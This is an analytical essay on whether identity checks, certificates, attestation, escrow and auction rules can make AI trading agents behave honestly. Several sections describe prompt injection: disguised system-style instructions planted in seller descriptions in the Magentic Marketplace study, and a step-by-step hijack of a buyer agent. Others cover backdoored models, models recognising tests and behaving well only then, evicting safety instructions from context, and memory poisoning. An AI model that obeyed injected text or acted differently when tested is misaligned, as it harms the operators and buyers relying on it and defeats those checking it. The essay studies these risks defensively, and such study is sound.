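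Other assessments from the time are mostly unfavourable. Woo, Nah and Choi (2010), in *An empirical analysis of the effect of the real-name system on internet bulletin boards*, found fewer posts, comments and participants after the rule, and more deletions. Cho and Kim object that this study covered only ten days on either side of the change, and they found no lasting fall in participation. A legal study, *Identifying the Problem* (2009), judged the system relatively ineffective at reducing online libel. Poynter (2012) reports that malicious comments fell by only 0.9%, according to the Korean regulator's study, and that hackers flooded Korean sites, presumably in search of the identity data.

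### When verified users behaved worse

By April 2012 the identity verification rule was being phased out, and some news sites had already stopped verifying users. Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, compared sites with and without the check. They collected 13,219 political comments from 26 news sites during a two-week election campaign and searched them for abusive words. On the five sites that still verified identities, 18.1% of comments were abusive, compared with 11.5% on the other 21.

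This doesn't show that verification made people ruder. Each site decided whether to keep the check, and sites with quarrelsome readers may have had more reason to keep it. The readerships differed, with people who wrote ten or more comments in the fortnight producing 48% of the comments on the verifying sites and 21% elsewhere. Cho and Kwon matched commenters by how much they wrote and still found the verified group more abusive, but matching on quantity can't correct for differences in temperament or in what the sites published.

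A separate comparison in the same data gives more support to identification. Some commenters logged in through a social network account, which showed their profile to other readers. Abuse appeared in 10.7% of their comments, compared with 17.0% for people who used an ordinary account. Perhaps being visible to peers restrains people more than being traceable by the authorities. People who planned to be abusive may also have avoided linking their profiles.

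Studies from China also found different effects for different kinds of conduct. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* compared two investment platforms that introduced real-name verification at different times, and found that information quality improved on the platform that had adopted it. The staggered timing makes this a better test than a comparison of sites with permanently different policies. Information quality is also closer to honesty than swearing is. Li and Hui's short paper on anonymity and piracy examined more than 1.9 million posts on three Chinese forums around the real-name policy of June 2017, and found that piracy fell very briefly but rose in the long run.

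The evidence on people gives some support to the idea that identification improves conduct, but not enough to expect that it normally will. A person who can be identified may feel embarrassed or worry about prosecution, but for identification to change an agent's behavior, the agent has to count the penalty among the payoffs it weighs, or an operator has to bear the penalty and change the agent in response.

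### Certificates on phishing sites

Shikiar supports his case for agent identity with the history of online shopping. In his account, the browser padlock gave people a reason to trust a stranger's website with their card number, and trade grew once the industry shared a standard. But phishing sites can display the padlock too, as Jøsang's account of online banking showed, because the identity behind the padlock's certificate is easy to obtain.

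A thief who wants to imitate a bank can register a web address that differs from the bank's by one letter. If the certification authority checks only who controls the address, the thief passes the check without lying and receives a genuine certificate.

The share of phishing sites with valid certificates measures how easily thieves pass the check. Even a high share wouldn't show that identification has no effect on conduct, because it leaves out honest sites and anyone the check discouraged. The padlock, like the supplier's certificate, is informative to a customer only if honest sites are more likely than phishing sites to have it. For example, if 95% of honest sites and 50% of phishing sites had certificates, seeing the padlock would nearly double the odds that a site is honest.

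Advocates of stronger credentials can fairly reply that a certificate for a web address need not lead to anyone a victim could sue, whereas Indicio and GLEIF want credentials that lead to a passport holder or a registered company. The failure of the padlock is therefore evidence against weak identity checks, but not necessarily against stricter ones. It still weakens Shikiar's analogy, because buyers' greater willingness to shop online doesn't show that sellers became more honest.

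### Deception in a market of registered agents

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which language-model agents acting for customers dealt with others acting for restaurants or building contractors. The smaller version had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

Every agent had to register by submitting a name and a description of its service, and received a token in return. It attached the token to each search, message, offer and payment, so the market could attribute every action to an account. The registration procedure did not check whether the description was true.

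The researchers exploited this gap by changing how some businesses were described. Some descriptions included invented awards, such as a listing in the Michelin guide, or made-up reviews and popularity figures. Others warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Two more contained text disguised as a system instruction. The milder one told customers' agents always to choose the business, while the stronger one was written as an emergency alert and accused competitors of E. coli outbreaks and credit card fraud.

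How well this worked depended on the customer's model. Bansal and colleagues measured how many payments a manipulative business received, out of a possible three:

- Sonnet 4.5 showed virtually no susceptibility to any of the tactics.
- GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually paid such businesses less than once on average, but the emergency alert raised Gemini's average to 1.6 in the restaurant market.
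- GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were much more vulnerable, and the disguised instructions often captured all of their payments.
- Fake credentials and reviews also won extra payments from GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

These were 2025 models, and later ones may resist better. But regardless of the model, a registered account with a valid token could advertise an award it had never won.

The experiment still doesn't show whether identification improves conduct. Every business was registered in every version, so there was no anonymous market for comparison. The researchers wrote the false descriptions themselves, so no agent chose to lie. Bansal and colleagues also describe their markets as static, meaning that neither the agents nor the market had to learn from earlier requests. A business that lied therefore had no worse prospects afterward. In the terms of the translation trade, the penalty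 *L* was zero, so identification could not deter lying.

A proper test would let the sellers write their own descriptions and reward them for profit. Some markets would give each seller a lasting identity, and others would issue a new one after every trade. Half the markets of each kind would fine sellers for false claims. Comparing the four combinations would separate the effect of a lasting identity from the effect of the fine and show how much each effect depends on the other.

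Customers' agents in the same market tended to accept the first offer they received, 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the market. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 did so every time in some conditions. This complicates the accountability argument, because a buyer that pays the first bidder without comparing offers seems unlikely to check whether that bidder has cheated anyone.

### Hijacked agents with valid identities

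Holding operators accountable through signatures assumes that they control what their agents sign. An operator can lose that control over a language-model agent even while all the agent's credentials remain valid. The agent receives its operator's instructions as text, along with the web pages, messages and documents it works on, so it may treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. Attacks that exploit this are called prompt injection, and the disguised instructions in Magentic Marketplace were examples.

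In the translation trade, the attack could run as follows:

1. The operator gives its buyer agent a key and authority to spend 100, and asks it to find a good translator.
2. The agent reads the descriptions of several suppliers. One of them contains a line, laid out like a message from the system, that tells buyer agents to choose this supplier whatever else they have read.
3. The agent takes the line for a genuine instruction and places the order.
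4. It signs the payment with its own key. The marketplace checks the certificate, the fresh random number and the spending limit, and all three are in order.
5. The supplier sends worthless text, and the operator has lost 100.

The same can happen to a supplier. A document that a customer submits for translation might contain an instruction for the supplier's agent to leave out half the pages or reveal another customer's text. If the agent complied, it would still deliver the result under its own valid signature.

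Otsuka and colleagues locate most identity-related weaknesses in an agent's configuration, meaning its instructions, tools and credentials. An attacker can inject new instructions, steal the credentials or abuse the tools without changing the trained model. A certificate for the running process doesn't prevent this, because the agent may read malicious instructions after the certificate is checked. Otsuka and colleagues add that an agent's behavior can vary even without an attacker, since the same model can produce different outputs from identical inputs.

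Hijacking also makes a signature harder to interpret. The buyer's signature proves that someone used its key to approve the payment, but the operator never wanted this supplier. A dishonest operator could also falsely blame a hijacking. Delta's rule avoids the dispute by holding the customer responsible in either case. That gives operators a strong reason to protect their agents, although some will pay for attacks they could not have prevented.

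Signatures can still help to find the culprit. If the supplier signed the description containing the hostile line, the buyer can prove where the line came from, but there may be nobody to pursue if the agent picked it up from an unsigned review or web page.

Traceable authority helps most clearly once the operator notices that something is wrong, because the operator can then withdraw it. In Indicio's example, how quickly the operator does so determines whether a hijacker redeems Sarah's miles once or keeps draining the account. The operator may have little time. According to Biometric Update, Google's threat researchers observed a presumed attacker who used an AI coding chatbot and a group of agents to plan, build and launch a mass credential theft in under six hours.

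## Can a system admit only agents that will behave well?

Right after arguing that authentication is not enough to make agents behave well, Ramchurn and colleagues propose that a system be choosier about which agents it admits. Trusted third parties would issue certificates only to agents that meet standards of trustworthiness, and an agent could not sell until it met them. Such a certificate, unlike an ordinary identity certificate, would be evidence about what the agent will do.

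Their models come from consumer protection. The Kitemark and the CE mark indicate that a product meets British or European standards, and a British rule requires sellers to refund returned goods in full within 14 days. These are easy cases because an inspector can test one kettle and expect the next from the same factory to be similar, and anyone can read a seller's terms to see whether they include a refund.

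A certifier in the translation trade could likewise read the supplier's terms and use sample documents to test whether the supplier can translate legal Finnish. It is much harder to establish whether the supplier will spend 70 or 10 on its next customer.

### Roles for strangers

For the mechanics, Ramchurn and colleagues point to a system that IBM researchers built. In 2000 Mass, Herzberg and colleagues, in *Access Control Meets Public Key Infrastructure*, described how a business can assign roles to strangers, where a role is a group of key holders with the same permissions. It works as follows:

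1. A stranger presents a certificate, which may state a job or a skill instead of a name.
2. The system collects further certificates about the stranger and about the issuer, from addresses listed in the first one.
3. The system compares them with the resource owner's policy. Each rule in the policy lists the certificates that a role requires, who may issue them, and what values they must contain.
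4. If the certificates satisfy a rule, the stranger gets the role, and ordinary access control decides what that role may do.

The main example is a hospital that opens a database of anonymous medical records to researchers. Only cardiologists may see the cardiology records, and a cardiologist is a doctor with a certificate from a recognised hospital. The database's owner can recognise a hospital directly. Otherwise, two recognised hospitals must recommend the newcomer, each at a level above 1. The newcomer can then certify doctors and recommend other hospitals, so the group grows without a central authority.

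Two corrupt hospitals inside the group could also admit any number of other corrupt ones. The owner can limit the damage by capping the length of recommendation chains.

The policy cannot test anybody. It only converts issuers' opinions into permissions, and is no better than those opinions.

A role also leaves a good deal of freedom to an agent that can plan. Ramchurn and colleagues discuss this in describing Mass and Shehory's 2001 extension of the IBM system to open multi-agent systems. Their accountant agent reports fictitious profits without stepping outside its role, because the role permits it to prepare the accounts. An access rule could block the false figure only if the system already had the true one.

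Mass and Shehory therefore let the agent that assigned the role revise its policy as it sees the results of the role-holder's dealings with others. After a false report, that agent might also require an auditor's certificate, or stop accepting recommendations from whoever vouched for the accountant.

This remedy works only after someone has discovered a false report, and only if whoever assigned the role wants to act. The accountant's lie raises its own company's share price, so if that company assigned the role, it may be content with the policy as it is. A stock exchange would have more reason to change it.

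### Who applies for a certificate

A certificate of good conduct can do harm. Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 suppliers, 800 of them honest, and offers a voluntary certificate. Only 40% of the honest suppliers apply, because many already have regular customers. All the dishonest ones apply, because they depend on strangers. The lax test passes 95% of honest applicants and 90% of dishonest ones.

| | Apply | Certified | Not certified |
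|---|---|---|---|
| Honest suppliers (800) | 320 | 304 | 496 |
| Dishonest suppliers (200) | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Share honest | 62% | 304/484, about 63% | 496/516, about 96% |

A buyer that picks a supplier at random gains 130 × 0.8 − 100 = 4 on average. Buying only from certified suppliers loses about 18, while buying only from uncertified ones gains about 25. Economists call this adverse selection, where an offer most strongly attracts the applicants the offerer least wants.

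The test slightly favours honest applicants, but dishonest suppliers are more likely to apply. An honest supplier has a 0.4 × 0.95 = 38% chance of getting a certificate, and a dishonest one has a 90% chance. The certificate therefore lowers the buyer's estimate of *p*.

Suppose the marketplace introduces a stricter test, which passes 90% of honest applicants and 10% of dishonest ones. If the same suppliers apply, 288 honest and 20 dishonest ones get certificates, so about 94% of certified suppliers are honest. Of the 692 suppliers without certificates, 512 are honest. That is 74%, below the 77% at which hiring starts to pay, so the buyer should now hire only certified suppliers.

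A stricter test can also change who applies. Suppose buyers hire only certified suppliers, and each certificate covers one trade. Under the lax test, applying is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81 to a cheat and 0.95 × 30 = 28.5 to an honest supplier, so an application fee of 40 would drive out the honest suppliers and keep the cheats. Under the strict test, applying is worth 0.1 × 90 = 9 to a cheat and 0.9 × 30 = 27 to an honest supplier, so a fee of 15 would drive out the cheats and keep the honest suppliers.

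Ramchurn and colleagues would make certification compulsory for sellers, so honest suppliers could not stay in the market without a certificate. But making certification compulsory does not make up for a poor test. If all 1,000 suppliers took the lax test, 760 honest and 180 dishonest ones would pass. About 81% of certified suppliers would then be honest, compared with 80% of all suppliers.

### Seals on untrustworthy websites

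Adverse selection of this kind seems to have occurred on the early commercial web. TRUSTe and BBBOnLine were American organisations that let websites display a seal if they met certain privacy rules. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared their member lists with independent evidence of how sites behaved.

The evidence came from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software entered a new email address into every sign-up form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also downloaded each program that a site offered, installed it on a separate virtual computer, and scanned for spyware. Edelman used the results for about half a million of the most visited sites.

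| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 94.6% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 97.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 99.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 97.5% |

Of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal, 50 were untrustworthy. At the rate for sites without the seal, about 23 would have been. A visitor who looked for the seal was therefore more than twice as likely to land on an untrustworthy site as one who chose sites without it, although the great majority of sites in both groups were fine.

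The difference might arise because sites with seals tend to be complicated commercial ones, which have more ways to fail an automated test. When Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, the difference was smaller but still statistically significant.

In a reply to an earlier version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes wrongly rated sites as untrustworthy. It also said that one of the four sites Edelman had singled out had never held a certificate and was on the member list by mistake. The two organisations did measure different things, since a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still satisfy TRUSTe's rules. Edelman replies in effect that visitors care about the emails and take a seal as a sign of good business practice in general. He also discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's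 advisory board.

TRUSTe called its process rigorous and reported that an average of 12% of applicants did not earn certification. That figure alone doesn't rule out adverse selection, because it doesn't show how many rejected applicants were dishonest or how many honest sites never applied.

BBBOnLine vetted its applicants more thoroughly. It required membership of a local Better Business Bureau and a satisfactory record of handling complaints, while TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments. BBBOnLine's better result is consistent with the arithmetic for a stricter test, but the evidence is weak. At the ordinary rate, about seven of its 287 sites would have failed. Three did, and the difference could be due to chance. Among complicated sites alone, Edelman's estimate for the BBBOnLine seal is negative, but it is not statistically significant either.

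BBBOnLine's strictness also limited how many applicants it could certify. It had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog, and it later closed the privacy programme to new applicants. A marketplace with millions of agents would need a test that is both strict and cheap to run.

Certifiers also have a financial reason to be lax. Sites paid TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year for a seal, and TRUSTe earned nothing when it refused one. Edelman suggests making certifiers liable for their worst errors, or requiring them to publish the complaints they receive. If a marketplace could recover a cheated buyer's 100 from the certifier, the certifier would have to weigh each fee against the losses a bad supplier might cause.

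### Testing suppliers before they trade

The strict test in the example caught nine cheats in ten. The obvious way to screen for good behavior is to give each applicant sample jobs and grade the results. A marketplace could order translations of documents for which it already has good versions, and reject any supplier that returns junk.

Detecting rare failures takes many samples. If a supplier fails at random on one job in 100, it has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37% chance of completing 100 sample jobs without a fault. To be 95% sure of catching such a supplier, the marketplace needs 299 samples. The samples must also resemble real work, because a supplier that handles short letters perfectly may fail on a 90-page contract.

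Such tests measure ability reasonably well, since a supplier that cannot translate legal Finnish can't pretend otherwise for long, but they measure willingness poorly. An agent has no customers before admission, so it knows that every job it receives is a test. A dishonest supplier spends 70 on each sample, then 10 on each job once it has the certificate. Its operator only has to change its instructions on the day it is admitted.

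In a language-model agent, the switch can also be inside the model. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026), a survey of risks in agent systems, lists backdoors that someone creates by fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new examples). A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input, so a tester who doesn't know the trigger sees only the good behaviour.

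A model may also notice unintended signs that it is being tested, such as an invented company name or a suspiciously tidy document. AI developers have reported that some models said partway through a test that they seemed to be in one. Such a remark shows that the model can recognise some tests, but not that it would have acted differently with a real customer. A model that makes no such remark may still have recognised the test.

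A strict test can fail even if dishonest suppliers recognise it only some of the time. Suppose they recognise it half the time, and then behave well and pass as often as honest suppliers. Their pass rate rises from 10% to 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%. With the same applicants as before, 288 honest and 100 dishonest suppliers now get certificates, so only 74% of certified suppliers are honest, compared with 84% of uncertified ones. In this example, certified suppliers become less likely to be honest than uncertified ones once dishonest suppliers recognise about a third of the tests.

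Testers can respond by making tests look like ordinary business. SiteAdvisor's software signed up to websites with new email addresses, and the sites had no obvious way to distinguish it from a customer. One address it gave to maxmoolah.com, a site with a TRUSTe seal, received 485 emails a week. TRUSTe said it planted addresses too.

A marketplace could similarly admit suppliers on probation and place some test orders under the names of ordinary buyers. It would have to pay the supplier's price of 100 for each test order and keep its test accounts from becoming recognisable. It would also have to admit some cheats, because test orders can pass for real ones only if suppliers on probation also receive real orders.

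### What attestation proves about a language-model agent

Testing has another weakness, which is that the agent that passed the test may not be the one that serves the customer. Attestation addresses this by providing evidence of which software an agent is running. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, propose a version for language-model agents that work across company boundaries. In the translation trade, it would work like this:

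1. **Approval.** The supplier's company records the model it has approved, the tools the agent may use, and a hash of the system prompt. The system prompt is the agent's standing instructions, and the hash is a digest of them. The company's certificate authority signs this record as part of the agent's identity token.
2. **Measurement.** When the supplier contacts the buyer, software outside the model checks which model is running and which code the tools call, and hashes the current system prompt.
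3. **Signed report.** The supplier sends these measurements in a signed report. In the strongest schemes a security chip signs it, with a key that the operator cannot extract. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could simply report the approved values.
4. **Comparison.** The buyer checks both signatures and compares the report with the approved record. If anything differs, it refuses to deal.

The buyer then knows that the supplier is running the configuration its own company approved, but not whether that configuration is any good. The hash doesn't reveal the prompt, and a prompt that tells the agent to send junk to first-time customers would still match its hash if the company had approved it.

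Attestation becomes much more informative if an independent certifier reads the prompt, tests the whole configuration and signs the approved record itself. If the agent's attested configuration matches that record, the buyer knows it is dealing with the version that passed the test. The buyer would also notice if the operator changed the agent's instructions on the day of admission.

Nguyen and Husain tested their design against simulated attacks, using agents built on five models. Some attacks failed even without the attestation check, because the model refused to comply.

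| Attack | Stopped before the attestation check was added | Stopped afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the model for another | 0% | 100% |
| Someone replaces a tool with a harmful version | 81% | 100% |
| Someone rewrites the system prompt | 27% | 100% |

The perfect scores are limited evidence, because comparing hashes will always catch a changed prompt if the measurement is truthful. In the simulation, the same process took and compared the measurements, with no signed report, so the experiment did not test whether a dishonest operator could fake a report. The design also does not measure the computer the agent runs on. The system contained 84% of attacks with identity checks, attestation and permission checks all switched on, up from 43% with none.

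Nguyen and Husain also found that one model refused an attack that another carried out. A certifier that tested the supplier on one model therefore can't assume that the result holds after the model changes, even if the prompt and tools stay the same.

### Why a known model can still surprise the buyer

Even if the attestation is flawless and the buyer has read the prompt, the buyer still can't work out how the supplier will treat every document. If a page holds 500 words and each could be any of 10,000, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible pages. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber any set of tests. The practical way to find out what a large language model does with a particular document is to run it on that document, and even then a second run may give a different result.

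The document may also contain a prompt injection, and Nguyen and Husain state that their attestation does not defend against such hidden instructions.

Wibowo and Polyzos describe a way to disable the prompt without editing it. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so some systems drop the oldest text when a conversation grows too long. An attacker can keep up a harmless conversation until the system drops the safety instructions at the beginning, then make the harmful request. Checking a hash of the stored prompt would not reveal the attack, because the stored copy is unchanged. The survey recommends pinning such instructions so that the system never removes them.

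An agent with long-term memory is even harder to predict. Someone who gets a false record into that memory can influence the agent weeks later, in a conversation with a different customer. If the supplier has stored a note that a certain client accepts rough drafts, it may send that client rough drafts although its approved model and prompt haven't changed.

Xu and colleagues try to narrow this gap by checking an agent's current state before work begins. They argue that an agent's credentials are usually static, while its context, memory and workload keep changing. Their verifier therefore challenges the agent to provide evidence of its present state. This could expose an unreliable supplier that is overloaded or has lost track of the job. It reveals much less about honesty, since a supplier with plenty of capacity and the right context can still decide to send junk.

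### Changes after admission

A certificate describes an agent as it was when the certifier examined it. The operator may replace the model, rewrite the prompt or add a tool the following week. According to Wibowo and Polyzos, fine-tuning on very few examples can undo a model's safety training. Attestation can detect some of these changes, but only when somebody checks. In the simulation by Nguyen and Husain, the check ran once, when a request first entered the group of organisations, and was not repeated when the request reached other agents.

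The simplest response is to let certificates expire and retest the agent before renewing them. This helps more when the tests are more frequent. Suppose a supplier makes one trade a day and starts selling junk immediately after its yearly test. If nobody reports it, it can earn the extra 60 on 364 trades, or 21,840, before the next test. With monthly tests, it can earn about 1,740. If the supplier knows the test date, it can also behave well for just that day.

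The certifier could also cancel the certificate whenever the agent's configuration changes. This suits an agent whose operator updates it twice a year. If the operator updates it every few days, the certifier must either retest the agent constantly or exempt small changes, even though changing a single sentence in a prompt can have a large effect.

A certifier that learns of misconduct between tests can revoke the certificate. In the IBM system, each certificate has a serial number, and the issuer publishes a signed list of the numbers it has revoked, with reasons. The buyer's software checks this list before relying on a certificate. Each list is valid for a set period, and the software may keep using its copy until the list expires. If the period is a day, a revoked supplier may go on finding customers for up to a day.

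These mechanisms only work if the issuer uses them. TRUSTe had revoked two certifications in ten years, according to a TRUSTe fact sheet that Edelman cites. He also counted 3,416 user complaints since January 2003, and TRUSTe found that none of them required a member to change anything. TRUSTe replied that complaints had led to severe sanctions, including its public termination of Gratis Internet, a company that New York's attorney general later sued. Edelman notes that TRUSTe had cleared the same company after an investigation in 2004.

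Re-testing lapsed too. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2015) alleged that TRUSTe had failed to carry out promised annual recertifications more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014), TRUSTe's chief executive expressed regret but called the problems isolated and said the company had done most of the reviews. Visitors to sites with TRUSTe's seal could not tell which sites had been reviewed recently.

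The design by Mass and colleagues helps protect buyers against a negligent issuer by letting other parties issue negative certificates, which are signed warnings against trusting an agent or giving it a certain role. No supplier would direct a buyer to warnings about itself, so the buyer's policy specifies where to look for them. A cheated customer can warn others while the supplier's original certificate is still valid. But a rival can issue a false warning just as easily, so the buyer also has to decide whose warnings to believe.

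## Can the rules of an exchange remove the chance or the reason to cheat?

A marketplace operator who cannot distinguish good suppliers from bad ones can still choose the rules they trade under. Ramchurn and colleagues note that designers of auctions, voting and similar mechanisms assume agents are completely self-interested, so the rules have to work even on a supplier that would cheat whenever it would benefit.

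A rule can make cheating impossible or less profitable than honest work. In the translation trade, the first kind of rule removes the supplier's option of returning worthless text. The second kind leaves that option but lowers the supplier's gain from it, from 90 when the buyer pays in advance to less than the 30 that honest work earns.

### Rules that block an act

Narrow permissions, such as the access token that lets the supplier open only one document, are the simplest rules for removing the chance to cheat. Software outside the agent has to enforce them, because a hijacked agent may ignore a limit written into its own instructions. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo et al., 2026) proposes a layer between agents and the operating system that every input and action must pass through. The paper points out that many existing safeguards inspect only the parameters of a tool call, although the tool may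 then start another process that does more than the call declared. The proposed layer therefore ties each permission to the low-level operations the computer actually performs.

Permissions control which operations an agent performs, but they reveal little about the content it produces. Zou and colleagues describe an agent that uses its file-writing permission legitimately but writes something derived from a poisoned memory. An ordinary operating system would not detect the problem. Their design would track where the information came from, which could expose the poisoning. It would not expose a lazy translation, because the supplier needs the same permission to return a good Finnish translation as a bad one.

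Electronic institutions apply the same idea to messages between agents. Their designers divide a transaction into stages and specify which role may send which message at each stage. Software between the agents forwards a message only if the rules allow it. In an auction for the translation job, for example, each supplier could send one bid before the deadline and could not withdraw it after winning. The buyer could not award the job to a supplier that had never bid, and only the winner could announce a delivery. But a delivery notice has the correct form even if the attached text is worthless, and "my cost is 95" is a valid message from a supplier whose records show a cost of 70.

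Somebody also has to impose the rules on everyone. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, divide agent systems by how much governance the participants share. One organisation may govern every agent, or several may agree on rules for a shared environment. In the most open settings, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. An electronic institution suits the first two settings, but agents on the open internet can trade elsewhere.

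### Escrow and the buyer who rejects good work

In escrow, a third party holds the payment until some condition is met. Suppose an escrow service holds the buyer's 100 and releases it when the buyer accepts the translation. The buyer can keep a copy of the text whether or not they accept it.

| What happens | Supplier's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Good work, buyer accepts | 100 − 70 = 30 | 130 − 100 = 30 |
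| Good work, buyer rejects | −70 | 130 |
| Worthless work, buyer accepts | 100 − 10 = 90 | −100 |
| Worthless work, buyer rejects | −10 | 0 |

Under escrow, a buyer who receives junk will reject it, so the supplier can no longer profit by cheating. But a buyer who receives a good translation gains 130 by rejecting it and only 30 by accepting it. The buyer therefore gains an extra 100 by cheating, compared with the 60 the supplier could have gained without escrow. A supplier that expects the buyer to reject good work turns the job down.

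The problem is smaller when the buyer must return rejected goods. If rejecting the translation meant losing it, the buyer would accept, because accepting would leave it with 30 and rejecting would leave it with nothing. The buyer could still threaten to reject unless the supplier gave back part of the price. The supplier has already spent the 70, so it would be better off receiving 10 than nothing.

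### Handing the decision to an evaluator

Several recent proposals take the decision away from both parties. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain in which the client locks up the payment, the provider submits its work, and only a named evaluator can mark the job as completed. In *Quantifying Trust* (2026), an evaluator similarly checks the evidence of the work and then releases or refunds the fee. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), work that is hard to verify instead counts as successful unless the buyer challenges it within a set period. A panel of human experts or AI agents settles disputes that an algorithm can't resolve, and both sides back their claims with deposits.

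An evaluator can make some mistakes and still deter cheating. Suppose it approves 95% of good translations and 20% of worthless ones, and the supplier receives nothing for rejected work. Good translations then earn the supplier an average of 0.95 × 100 − 70 = 25, and worthless ones earn 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. If the evaluator approved 40% of worthless translations, they would earn 30 and the supplier would cheat. At a price of 100, honest work earns more only if the two approval rates differ by more than 60 percentage points.

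The evaluator can also be corrupt. Even if it could judge every translation perfectly, a supplier would gain by bribing it with anything less than 60 to approve junk. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, lists bribery and three other attacks, in which an attacker fills the pool of evaluators with false identities, runs both the provider and the evaluator, or interferes with the assignment of evaluators to insert its own.

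Independent checking has lagged behind registration. ERC-8004, another Ethereum protocol, provides for a registry of independent checks on agents' work. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the protocol on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*. They found that more than 170,000 agents had registered identities, but they found no confirmed deployment of the registry of checks on the blockchains' main networks.

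### An auction that rewards true costs

Some rules give an agent a reason to tell the truth. Suppose the buyer doesn't know what a translation should cost, and three suppliers, A, B and C, could do it properly for 70, 80 and 95. If the lowest bidder won and was paid its own bid, A would try to guess B's bid and bid just below it.

Suppliers don't need to guess under a different rule, where each submits one sealed bid and the lowest bidder wins but receives the second-lowest bid. Brandt, in *Cryptographic Protocols for Secure Second-Price Auctions*, describes this as a reverse Vickrey auction. In an ordinary Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If all three suppliers bid their true costs in the reverse auction, A wins, receives 80 and gains 10. The buyer gains 130 − 80 = 50.

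The table shows what A would gain from three possible bids, depending on the lowest bid among its rivals.

| Lowest rival bid | A bids 60 | A bids 70, its true cost | A bids 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | Wins, −5 | Loses, 0 | Loses, 0 |
| 80 | Wins, 10 | Wins, 10 | Loses, 0 |
| 90 | Wins, 20 | Wins, 20 | Wins, 20 |

The true bid does at least as well as the others in every row. A's bid determines only whether A wins, because a rival's bid sets the payment. A wants to win whenever the lowest rival bid is above 70 and to lose whenever it is below, and bidding 70 ensures both. The same reasoning applies to B and C, whatever they expect the others to bid.

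Rules are incentive-compatible if telling the truth is each participant's best choice. A supplier that falsely claimed "this job costs me 95" might get a better price in private bargaining, but here it would lose the job to B. This result depends on each supplier knowing its own cost. If the document is a bad scan and nobody knows how long the work will take, the supplier that most underestimates it may win.

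### The cheapest way to do the job badly

A fourth supplier, D, enters the auction, planning to return worthless text at a cost of 10. D also does best by bidding its true cost, so it bids 10. It wins, receives A's bid of 70 and returns the worthless text. D gains 60 and the buyer loses 70.

D's bid was truthful because the job, as D meant to do it, cost 10. The auction got suppliers to reveal their true costs, but nothing else. It also selected D over three suppliers that would have done good work, because doing the work properly made their costs higher.

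Paying only for approved work helps, but the evaluator has to be more accurate in an auction than at a fixed price. Suppose it approves every good translation and one in five worthless ones. At a fixed price of 100, worthless translations would earn an average profit of 10 and good ones 30. In the auction, D breaks even at a price of 50, because its work costs 10 and it expects to be paid one time in five. It therefore bids 50 and beats A, whose break-even price is 70. If D wins at a price of 70, its average profit is 0.2 × 70 − 10 = 4. To raise D's break-even price above A's, the evaluator must approve fewer than one in seven worthless translations.

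### Auctioneers who lie and bidders who collude

The sealed auction also depends on an honest auctioneer. A should receive 80, but it can't see B's bid. An auctioneer working for the buyer could claim that the second-lowest bid was 71 and save the buyer 9. If A expects this, it again has a reason to bid above its cost.

Ramchurn and colleagues observe that in a public auction, where everyone can hear the bids, the auctioneer can't invent a winning price, but bidders no longer do best by revealing their true valuations. Brandt thinks Vickrey auctions are rare in practice because the auctioneer may be dishonest and bidders are reluctant to reveal private values. For example, a supplier that has bid its true cost of 70 may negotiate next week with the same buyer, who now knows that cost.

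Bidders can collude without the auctioneer. If B agrees to bid 200, the second-lowest bid becomes C's 95. A then gains 25 instead of 10 and can share the extra 15 with B. The agreement is easy to keep because B could win only by bidding below A's 70, and would then receive 70 for work that costs it 80. If the winner were instead paid its own bid, A would have to bid almost 95 to profit from the deal, and B could undercut it.

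### Cryptographic repairs

Hsu and Soo's 2002 scheme, as Ramchurn and colleagues describe it, removes the permanent auctioneer. Bidders post encrypted bids on a shared board, and the system picks one of them at random to act as auctioneer. That bidder receives a key to compare the bids. Afterwards, the auctioneer, the winner and the second-placed bidder can use their own keys to check the result. The scheme adds a selection step and requires every bidder to be able to run the auction. It does not stop bidders from agreeing on their bids beforehand.

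Brandt keeps the auctioneer but limits what it can learn or change. Adapted to the translation auction, with prices from 60 to 100 in steps of 5, his method works as follows:

1. Each supplier marks "yes" or "no" next to each of the nine prices, depending on whether it would do the job for that amount. It encrypts every answer with a different key.
2. The auctioneer publishes all the encrypted lists in random order. Nobody can now change a bid or add one unnoticed.
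3. Starting at 60, the auctioneer asks for the keys to the answers at each price and moves upwards. It finds the first "yes" at 70, from A.
4. It continues with the other two lists until it finds another "yes", at 80. That is the price A receives.
5. The auctioneer publishes enough keys to prove that 80 is the second-lowest bid.

The auctioneer learns A's and B's bids, but all it learns about C is that C would not work for 75. The suppliers can check the price without trusting the auctioneer.

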